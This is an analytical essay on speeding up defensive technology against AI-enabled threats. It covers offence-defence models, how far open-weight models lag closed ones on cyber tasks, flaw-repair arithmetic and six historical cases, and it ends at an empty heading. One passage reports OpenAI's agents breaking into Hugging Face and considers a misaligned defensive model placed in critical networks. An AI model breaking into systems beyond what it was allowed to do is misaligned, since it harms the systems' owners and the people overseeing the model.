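Nielsen prefers to make the world outside the AI system safer. People dealt with fire this way, by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms rather than by making safe matches. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He warns that such defences often develop only as fast as institutions act, while AI could speed up the discovery of threats. If so, a charity that delivers a protective tool six months early may gain little when a new building code takes ten years.

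Nielsen supports protective technology. In his earlier notes, he asks how society can amplify it much more forcefully, and suggests safety taxes and a dedicated venture fund. He also finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protective work will be essential.

### Slowing the danger first

In the water example, delaying the attack model by five months would change the order just as bringing the repair tool forward by five months would. Delay also gives every remedy more time, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whereas a funder who speeds up a remedy has to pick the right one.

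Some writers therefore want to slow AI itself. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace observed that people gave serious attention to differential progress but little to actively slowing AI now. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* argues that the nightmare scenarios would not be a worry if everyone stopped building superintelligence, and asks why effective altruists and safety researchers haven't made a pause a top priority. *Pausing AI is progress* argues that people would use a pause for research and public reflection and have better choices afterwards, so the time would not be wasted.

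Forethought includes slowing risky applications in its portfolio but considers this less promising than speeding up beneficial ones, for two reasons. First, slowing is adversarial, because many people are sincerely trying to build these technologies and delay has real downsides, while almost everyone will support speeding up beneficial applications. Second, speeding up is easier because it needs no consensus. If one investor abandons a risky project, another may take it over.

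These are good reasons for a small charity deciding what to do now, but they don't settle which policy would reduce risk more, because an easy action may have a small effect. The point about replacement investors also applies to both policies. If other investors would replace one who leaves a risky project, other investors might also have funded the protective project anyway. People also disagree about whether some applications, such as surveillance, are beneficial, so not everyone will support them.

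Slowing a technology can be useful even if it doesn't stop it completely. Nielsen compares imperfect bans to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or greatly delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop, without any direct ban. A delay like this could matter most when the defence is far behind. If an attack capability will arrive three years before its defence, speeding up the defence by a few months can shorten the period of exposure, but the attack capability will still arrive first.

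### The missing measurement

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be making AI applications a focus, and that more than half might eventually do so. That recommendation depends on the size of the speed-ups, which they estimate at anywhere from weeks to years. Their estimate is a judgement about markets and wasn't measured in any project. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools for collective reasoning, decision support and coordination in more detail, but a design can't show how much sooner people will use a tool.

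Argument alone isn't enough to determine how much sooner an application arrives with help, because that depends on when it would have arrived otherwise. A funder could estimate that date by asking independent forecasters before announcing a grant. A better method would be to choose at random among equally promising projects and compare how many people use the funded and unfunded tools a year later. The funder would also have to track the tools' harmful counterparts, because a project that brings both forward by six months doesn't change which comes first.

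## When a head start for defenders lowers risk

How much a head start lowers risk depends on how many weaknesses there are, how fast defenders can fix them, how long attackers take to catch up, and how often attackers would have found the same weaknesses.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance between offence and defence can shift as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border may cost twice as much as a wall along half of it but be many times as useful, because an invader can go around the half-length wall. People often describe the balance as a fixed ratio, but if an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defence that costs $1 million, $6 million may not be enough to beat one that costs $2 million.

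In their model, an attacker's expected success depends on how much effort each side makes. For software, they measure success by the number of zero days the attacker obtains, meaning flaws that the attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker makes A units of effort and the defenders make D, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

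E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed. In a system with 1,000 flaws, the attacker expects 90 zero days if each side finds 100 flaws, and 250 if each finds 500. The number falls back to 90 if each finds 900, and to zero if each finds all 1,000. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling.

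If defenders outspend the attacker and always find four times as many flaws, the peak falls from 250 expected zero days to about 63, but it still comes when defenders have found half of the flaws. A head start lets defenders get past the peak before the attacker begins. If defenders have found 800 flaws by the time the attacker has gotten a similar tool and found 500, the attacker can expect 100 zero days.

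The model has three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are independent, nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and discoveries rise in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern still holds if discoveries overlap or become harder to make. New flaws are a bigger problem, because defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. The model also has only one round, so applying it to a head start, as above, goes beyond what it strictly covers.

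The formula makes two further assumptions that matter for hospitals and small firms. It treats a flaw as harmless once defenders know about it, although an attacker can still use a known flaw on any machine that lacks the fix. It also assumes that defenders make an effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with outdated security, points out that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

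OD-scaling doesn't apply to every kind of conflict. It is more likely when a defender can eventually cover every route of attack and full coverage of a route stops nearly all attacks along it. In missile defence, the defender probably can't cover every route, and more missiles on both sides seem to help the attacker. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, an average of two missiles get through when each side has ten, and twenty get through when each side has a hundred. Adding interceptors without limit wouldn't solve this, because they would get in each other's way.

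Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but biology looks less favourable to defenders than software. Programmers can copy a software fix to a million computers at almost no cost, whereas vaccinating people means manufacturing and injecting a dose for each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. A head start of a given length is therefore likely to help defenders less against a new pathogen than against a software flaw.

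None of this requires knowing whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance can refer to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do, or how difficult they are. It argues that finding ways to shift the balance further towards defence, whichever side it favours now, is more useful than judging who is ahead overall.

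### How capabilities spread from leaders to everyone else

A head start ends when attackers get the capability too, and falling training costs make that hard to prevent. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of better chips and more efficient training methods. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders also advance. A dangerous capability can therefore spread while the leading developers still have better models to use for defense.

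A better model doesn't always provide a defence, though. In an example from Pilz, Heim and Brown, even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker model. The leader's advantage could also disappear if models approach a performance ceiling, where a larger budget no longer buys much improvement. Defenders' ability to cope then depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

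Policymakers also need to know which level of capability worries them. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Someone worried about a race to build the most powerful AI has a frontier target, and needs to watch only a few developers with enormous computing clusters. AI that helps a novice hack a power grid is a fixed-capability target. The first model that can do this may be extremely expensive, but Toner observes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, so that inspectors eventually had to watch anyone with enough land.

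Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining a capability and everyone else getting it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks trying to restrict a capability forever would be ineffective and invasive. But she values a temporary delay, because it gives society time to prepare. She suggests measures such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into widely used security software, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these measures don't involve AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for measures that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

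Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, which postpones its end. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities, which moves its start earlier because a water company, for example, can begin preparing before the model exists. Forecasting doesn't require control over who gets the model, but somebody has to believe the forecast and pay for the preparations.

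Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, or several new threats might arrive at once. Critical infrastructure may also be very hard to overhaul in the time available.

### How many months defenders have

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the head start, since nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that people run on their own machines. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

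GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

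Other estimates are close to this range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on a comparison of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI, which published Lee and Barry's analysis, found that the lag in general AI capabilities has averaged four months since January 2026, so the general figure may understate how much time network defenders have.

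These figures show which past closed models open models have matched, but can't be used to predict when open models will match today's best. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of capability, a level closed models had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models will take to gain the remaining nine points. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will replicate the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

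In a later test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, an open-weight model that only equalled GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed there. Defenders of a similar network would be safer from such a model than you would expect from a lag of a few months, until somebody released a better open-weight model.

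The gap also differs between finding flaws and exploiting them. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models it was compared with at finding known flaws, but trailed two of them at developing ways to exploit flaws. British and American government testers found a wide gap in exploitation for another Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This helps defenders because they can repair many flaws without knowing how to build an attack. If open-weight models are already good at finding flaws, defenders may not need special access to a closed model for much of this work.

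Some observers think the head start is already gone. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restrictions could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. A test by Vals also suggests a small gap between open and restricted models. On two simulated corporate networks, DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73% of tasks and a restricted OpenAI model completed 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. However, *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for cyber defence, but defenders can't rely on having the full seven.

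Defenders could immediately lose their head start over anyone who obtains a stolen copy of the model, even if the public waits another six months. A rival developer could also catch up and choose a looser release policy. Defenders also lose time before they can start using the model. If a hospital takes two months to get approved for access and another month to buy the service, a six-month head start leaves it three months to do the work. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

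### A stock of 1,000 flaws

Suppose hospital software has 1,000 flaws, and defenders find 800 of them before attackers catch up. If maintainers fix 12% of the flaws found, 904 remain. If they fix 90%, 280 remain. These rates are invented, but they show that finding flaws helps little if few of them get fixed. At the 12% repair rate, even finding all 1,000 flaws would leave 880, while finding 800 and fixing 24% of them would leave 808.

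The length of the head start matters more when maintainers work quickly. Over six months, the two repair rates average 16 and 120 fixes a month. The table shows how many flaws remain if maintainers keep up these rates and have all 800 reports from the first day.

| Head start | Flaws left at 16 fixes a month | Flaws left at 120 fixes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 936 | 520 |
| 6 months | 904 | 280 |
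| 7 months | 888 | 200 |

Lengthening the head start from four months to seven removes another 320 flaws if maintainers are fast, but only 48 if they are slow. A developer that delays an open release by three months therefore does much more good if somebody also pays maintainers to work through the reports.

The benefit of a single head start doesn't last, because new code brings new flaws. If programmers add 50 flaws a month, the 280 remaining flaws would grow back to 580 in six months. A more capable model may also find flaws that the first one missed. Defenders would need early access to each new generation of models and enough staff to handle each new batch of reports.

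### Whether attackers would have found the same flaws

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used that flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw that a defender finds. If he is right, most repairs remove flaws that attackers would never have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) as the most sophisticated study of rediscovery up to that point. They say it supports Rescorla's claim, though not conclusively.

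The next table adds rediscovery to the example. It assumes that attackers find a certain share of the original 1,000 flaws, and that they are no more likely to find the fixed ones than the others. Each entry is the number of flaws that attackers find and can still use.

| Share of flaws attackers find | No fixes | 12% of reports fixed | 90% of reports fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 14 |
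| 20% | 200 | 181 | 56 |
| 80% | 800 | 723 | 224 |

When attackers find 5% of flaws, fixing 720 flaws removes only 36 that they could have used. When they find 80%, the same work removes 576. Rescorla's argument is therefore consistent with the formal model, because rediscovery is rare when attackers search little, and each fix prevents more harm as they search more.

AI could raise the rediscovery rate substantially, partly by making searches cheap. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For tasks at that level, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The older research on rediscovery predates such tools, so its conclusions may no longer hold.

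Attackers and defenders who use similar models may also find the same flaws, which helps defenders only if those flaws get fixed. Suppose attackers find 200 flaws, all among the 800 that defenders found. If maintainers fixed 90% of those, attackers can use only 20, compared with 56 if the two sides had searched independently. If maintainers fixed only 12%, attackers can use 176, barely fewer than the 181 in the table.

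Repairs can also reveal flaws to attackers. In the 20% case, attackers would have found 144 of the 720 fixed flaws on their own, but the other 576 fixes could lead them to flaws they would have missed. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. A large repair programme could therefore leave a hospital that updates slowly worse off for a while.

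That doesn't mean maintainers should keep flaws secret. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that openness about software helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to hide and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army has less reason to publish where its land mines are, since it has little to learn from outsiders. Swire's argument depends on programmers making the fixes and users installing them, so it is weakest for old equipment that nobody maintains.

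### Three dangers from unused capability

These models cover misuse, where people who gain access to a capability use it to attack others. A selective head start can reduce this risk if defenders finish their repairs in time and attackers would have found many of the same flaws. The reduction may be uneven. If banks fix their systems and small clinics don't, criminals can attack the clinics instead.

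A sudden surge of adoption is a different problem, because courts, regulators and workers would have little time to adjust, even if nobody meant any harm. If prices fall or a popular product appears, thousands of organisations might start using a capability they had ignored for years, all within a few months. Early adoption in government could help if it gave officials experience before the surge. But gated access could also make the surge larger, because the gap between what models can do and what most people use them for keeps growing while access is restricted. Widening access in stages would reduce this problem, but it would give some attackers access sooner.

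Defensive work can cause a surge in reported flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that people called "Black October" and that strained the people who respond to security incidents. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, as more people and money go into fixing the internet, but he expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

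The third danger is a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Toner says her argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover this danger, because society has long experience adapting to harmful uses of new technology but none dealing with machines more capable than people. Vetting users doesn't help if the danger comes from the model itself. A developer's own system may also be the first to have a new capability, so defenders might have no head start over it.

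This has already happened on a small scale. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Selective diffusion could help a little with misalignment. A misaligned system would find it harder to break into well-maintained computers, and alignment researchers with early access might discover the problem before many people depended on the model. But defenders who use the newest models often give them access to private code and critical networks. If such a model were misaligned, selective diffusion would have put it where it could do the most damage. That is a reason to limit what a defensive tool can do by itself. For example, it could be allowed to propose a repair, but a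 person would have to approve and install it.

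## Earlier attempts to put defensive technology first

AI is too new to provide much evidence of how often defenders finish their work before a head start ends, but older technologies provide more. Governments, companies and charities have tried several times to deploy a protective technology before a danger arrived or grew, and auditors and historians have examined some of the results.

Six of these attempts can suggest what helps a defence arrive on time, but they can't prove it. People remember programmes that clearly succeeded or failed, so the list probably omits modest ones, such as a programme that brought a safety device forward by three months. Official audits are good sources on money, dates and contracts, but they can't show what would have happened without the 1999 repairs or the 2020 vaccine orders.

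### Year-2000 software repair

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The owners of payroll systems, power stations and bank computers had to find and correct these dates before 1 January 2000.

The US government relied heavily on supervision to deal with the Year 2000 computer problem. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, credits steady oversight by both houses of Congress, regular progress reports, and a presidential council that worked with states, companies and other countries. The deadline also helped. In Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000), Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, recalled that managers realised their programmes would stop if they neglected the problem, and that they would have to answer for it.

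The cost was much harder to predict than the date. Testimony from June 1999, also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, put the expected federal cost at $8.7 billion, up from $2.3 billion in February 1997. The estimate rose by $1.2 billion between February and May 1999. The repairs also delayed other federal computing projects. Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000) put the final federal cost at $8.5 billion over four years, and the total for government and private industry at $100 billion.

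The date passed with only minor disruptions, and people have argued ever since about whether the spending was necessary. Sceptics point to Italy, Russia and other countries that spent far less and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that American companies had already repaired. Both could be partly right, since the same budget may have covered both essential repairs to a payment system and new office computers that were due anyway. GAO considers the effort a success, but it had a stake in that verdict because it had pressed agencies to do the work. Its review includes an appendix of about 14 pages listing its own reports and testimony on the subject.

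Organising a response to the date error was unusually easy, because everyone knew what the flaw was and when it would cause trouble. There was also no adversary looking for computers that nobody had repaired, as there is with criminal attacks.

### Web encryption through Let's Encrypt

In 2015, most web pages travelled unencrypted, so whoever ran a network along the way, such as the owner of a café's router, could read or alter them. To encrypt its pages, a site needs a certificate, a file in which a recognised authority confirms that the site controls its web address. Site owners often had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

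Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service launched in late 2015, made certificates free and automated the work of obtaining them. A program on the site's server requests a certificate, and the service issues it after checking that the program controls the address, for example by asking it to put a particular file on the site. The program can then install the certificate and later renew it automatically. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, explain that this saves labour and avoids configuration mistakes that can create security problems. Large hosting companies and makers of server software built the service into their products, so many site owners had little or nothing left to do.

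The share of page loads that were encrypted grew from 39% to over 80% worldwide in four years, and to nearly 90% in the United States, according to ISRG (2019), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt. *Let's Encrypt* reports that the service had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019. The number of domain names is the better measure of its reach, because certificates last only 90 days and each renewal adds to the certificate count.

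These figures come from the people who built the service, and the rise had other causes. Browser makers were already pushing sites to encrypt, and in 2018 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure". Browser and operating-system makers also choose which certificate authorities to trust, and Increment notes that they sometimes remove one for violating their rules. If they had not trusted Let's Encrypt, its certificates would have produced warnings instead of secure connections. It's hard to say how much of the growth came from free certificates and how much from browser pressure, since each made the other more effective. For example, Google could more easily press small sites to encrypt once certificates were free.

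This case comes close to Buterin's ideal, because encryption protects a connection no matter who runs the site. A certificate doesn't help anyone break into a computer, so the service could give certificates to everyone without deciding who deserved them. Fraudsters can still get certificates for fake banks, which may make the fakes look more convincing.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed to get Covid vaccines developed and manufactured quickly. A company normally waits for good trial results before paying for large-scale production. Under Warp Speed, the government ordered doses in advance and companies began making them while trials were still running. This risked producing worthless doses of a vaccine that failed, but it meant that doses of a successful one would be ready months sooner.

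Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that officials chose vaccines that stimulate the immune system in different ways, so that one scientific setback wouldn't make them all fail. Developers followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as overlapping some trial phases with each other and with animal studies, so much of the time saved came from waiting less between steps.

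Money couldn't immediately solve every problem. FDAnews reported that one vaccine plant waited four to 12 weeks for materials that normally shipped within a week. By December 2020, the government had given priority to 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts, and the Army Corps of Engineers was supervising factory expansions.

Regulators had authorised two of the vaccines by February 2021, and GAO's online tracker later listed a third. The first authorisation came seven months after Warp Speed's launch. Vaccine development can take 15 years, but that comparison exaggerates what the programme achieved, because an emergency authorisation requires less than a full licence and scientists had worked on the underlying technologies for years. Covid was also so common that trials quickly recorded enough infections to show whether a vaccine worked. Pfizer, which made the first vaccine authorised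 in America, had paid for its own development, though the government had ordered 100 million doses. The programme very probably brought mass vaccination forward, but the audits don't establish by how many months.

Delivering doses was also easier to plan than vaccinating people, which still required staff, appointments and willing patients. GAO's later review described difficulties with the first vaccinations.

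### Project BioShield and the anthrax vaccine

In 2001, anthrax spores sent by post made 22 people in the United States ill and killed five. Congress wanted companies to develop vaccines and drugs against such attacks, but these products have almost no ordinary customers. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 made the government a guaranteed buyer and let it sign contracts up to eight years before it expected a product to be licensed. Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the first ten years, but later withdrew or transferred $2.291 billion of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

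GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) explains the weakness of this arrangement. The government promised to buy a successful product but paid only on delivery, so the company bore the risk of failing to develop one. VaxGen, a small biotechnology firm, won the first contract in November 2004. It agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, including 25 million within two years. The existing vaccine required six doses over 18 months, and officials wanted one that took no more than three.

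The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, signed the contract when VaxGen was still at least a year from finishing its mid-stage trials. One ASPR official put the chance of success at 80% to 90%. VaxGen put it at 10% to 15%, but accepted the terms because it expected ASPR to be flexible about the deadline. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at this stage generally has a 30% chance of success and needs another five to eight years.

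ASPR extended the deadline by two years, but VaxGen had other problems. It never had more than 120 staff, and important scientists left. At the start, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet issued guidance on what data it would require before allowing the vaccine's use in an emergency. In November 2006, the FDA blocked VaxGen's next trial over doubts about the vaccine's stability, and the government cancelled the contract the following month. CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reported that President Bush signed a law to revive BioShield on the day of the cancellation. The law let companies receive up to half of a contract's value for reaching milestones before delivery.

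Because the government paid on delivery, it lost more time than money on the doses. It had also relied on one supplier. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had funded two developers of the new vaccine, knowing that vaccines often fail, but ASPR's purchase contract backed only VaxGen. Warp Speed backed six candidates. If six candidates each have a 30% chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Warp Speed's candidates weren't independent, since they all targeted the same part of the virus, but its odds were still much better than if it had backed only one.

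BioShield's later record is better. After 15 years, BARDA, the agency that funds late-stage development, reported 27 projects and ten FDA approvals. ASPR (2024) counted 39 products over 20 years, at a cost of more than $12 billion. Three were already approved when BioShield bought them, and 22 of the other 36 have since been approved. These official totals don't show how many products companies would have developed without BioShield, though the lack of other buyers suggests not many.

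Approval and purchase also don't guarantee that a product will be useful in an attack. Researchers can't infect people with anthrax to test a vaccine, so the FDA relies on evidence from animals. Stockpiles also expire. GAO found in 2007 that more than $12 million worth of the older anthrax vaccine had already expired, and warned that losses could exceed $100 million a year. The armed forces used large quantities of the same vaccine, but they and the health department kept separate stocks, so soldiers didn't use the civilian doses before they expired.

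### Sharing nuclear locks with a rival

A country is sometimes safer when its enemy has better protection. During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. A rogue Soviet officer could have killed millions of Americans, so a lock on a Soviet warhead protected both countries. The title of Ding's study of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer*, sums up the idea.

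The main instrument was contact between experts. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a record of such contact can be critical for later cooperation. The result is hard to quantify, because the absence of an unauthorised launch doesn't show that the locks prevented one. Telling a rival about a lock also doesn't ensure that its army will install it, and American forces took years to install theirs.

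Locks are unusually suitable for sharing because they don't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate. Other kinds of help are harder to limit. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States and China worked together on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. The United States was ahead in all these fields and China was eager to learn, so a scientist who came to talk about safety might have taught the hosts other things too. RAND sees a similar danger in helping China make its AI safer, and suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting than technical matters.

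Political rivalry can also stop this cooperation. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats, China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026. Unofficial meetings can preserve working relationships, but the participants have no authority to order security improvements such as new locks.

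### Missile defence

The objection that a missile shield looks like preparation for an attack can apply even to a weak shield. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 100. The shield barely matters against a full attack. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 850 of the warheads, the shield cuts the retaliation from 150 warheads to 50.

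In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their missile defences to two sites each, a limit later reduced to one. Each side could then be confident of retaliating, and had less reason to build more missiles. Ronald Reagan challenged this approach in March 1983 with what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight.

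In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructed the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to prevent them from retaliating. American intelligence had similarly thought that Soviet defences would do little against a full American attack but could be valuable against weakened retaliation.

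The Soviet defence industry saw an opportunity and, in July 1985, won approval for two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on weapons in space, though many of their projects predated SDI. A Soviet commission had already concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In May 1987, the Soviet Union launched a mock-up of a laser satellite, but a software error stopped it from reaching orbit.

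By then, Soviet planners were turning to cheaper ways of defeating a shield. They studied faster-burning engines, which would give the defence less time to fire, and missiles that rotated so that a laser couldn't keep heating one spot. Another design gave each missile between five and ten second stages, so that the defence would face several targets early in the flight. Most of these projects used proven technology. The Soviet Union never deployed this set of missile countermeasures, but Podvig argues that having the plans gave its leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in nuclear weapons without first securing limits on SDI.

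The United States never built the missile shield planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The programme was meant to make nuclear missiles less useful, but it encouraged the Soviet Union to improve them. Three of the Soviet projects to counter SDI had reached flight tests by 1990, and one of them, an anti-satellite system, entered service in April 1991. Russia tested a gliding warhead from another of the three again in 2004 and presented it as a response to newer American missile defences.

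Some dispute Podvig's conclusion that SDI obstructed disarmament. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that the program played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. A common version of this argument is that SDI forced the Soviet Union into a technological race it couldn't afford. Podvig found little support for that in the documents, which show that few of the Soviet projects were new and most never got beyond research on paper. His evidence comes largely from one official's papers, but they date from the time of the decisions, so they are more reliable than later recollections on either side.

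### What the successes had in common

Year-2000 repair, web encryption and Warp Speed achieved most of their goals. BioShield had mixed results, the effect of sharing nuclear locks is uncertain, and SDI failed to produce a missile shield. The table compares the six efforts on four conditions that might explain why their results differed. The entries are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

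| Case | Clear demand | Committed buyer | Automated last step | Mandate or default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 repair | Yes, with a fixed date | Each system's owner | Mostly no | Official oversight |
| Web encryption | Yes, with pressure from browsers | Donors and sponsors | Yes | Built into hosting and servers |
| Warp Speed | Yes | Government | No | Priority for supplies only |
| BioShield | Unclear for VaxGen | Government, on delivery | No | None for most civilians |
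| Nuclear locks | Depended on the rival | Each government | Partly, once installed | Only within each country |
| Missile defence | Disputed | Government | Never built | None, and a treaty limited it |

Clear demand best distinguishes the successes from the failures. In all three successes, people could agree on what a finished job looked like: a payroll program that handled the new year, an encrypted page or a vaccine that passed its trial. VaxGen, by contrast, signed its contract before anyone knew what the FDA would require. A health agency that wants an AI outbreak detector could avoid this mistake if, before inviting bids, it published the test the detector must pass.

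A committed buyer with plenty of money helps, but it wasn't enough for SDI or VaxGen. The terms of payment may matter as much as the amount. Warp Speed took on some of the companies' risk of failure, while BioShield at first left that risk with VaxGen, a firm with 120 employees. Paying for milestones is a reasonable compromise when a small developer has the best idea, and backing several developers protects the buyer if that idea fails.

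Of the six efforts, only web encryption fully automated the last step, and it most resembles AI tools that repair software. A site owner with no technical staff could get and renew a certificate. In the year-2000 effort, people repaired a huge amount of software by hand, but they needed years, a deadline and about $100 billion. A small hospital is unlikely to get comparable help with ordinary security flaws. Subsidised access to a model that finds flaws would give it more repairs to make, while software that installs tested fixes automatically would reduce the work.

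Defaults can reach people whom mandates and persuasion miss. When a hosting company turns on encryption for all its customers, inattentive customers get the same protection as careful ones. Federal agencies needed hearings and progress reports to get a similar result in 1999. But defaults require a company that already serves most of the people who need protection, and nothing like that exists for giving vaccines or locking another country's warheads.

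The three successes were also against threats that could do little in response, an advantage AI defences may lack. The calendar was fixed, and the coronavirus evolved but couldn't deliberately interfere with vaccine production. People who wanted to intercept web traffic had no easy way to break the encryption. The Soviet Union could respond to SDI, and it found inexpensive ways to do so before the shield existed. Criminals can likewise change their methods when hospitals improve their defences.

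In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, proposed the test that extra defence should cost less than the extra offence needed to overcome it. Podvig's evidence suggests that SDI would have failed this test, while free certificates easily pass it. Repairing a software flaw passes if attackers must then spend more to find another flaw than defenders spent on the repair. This becomes less likely as AI makes finding flaws cheaper.

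## What competitions show about AI that repairs software

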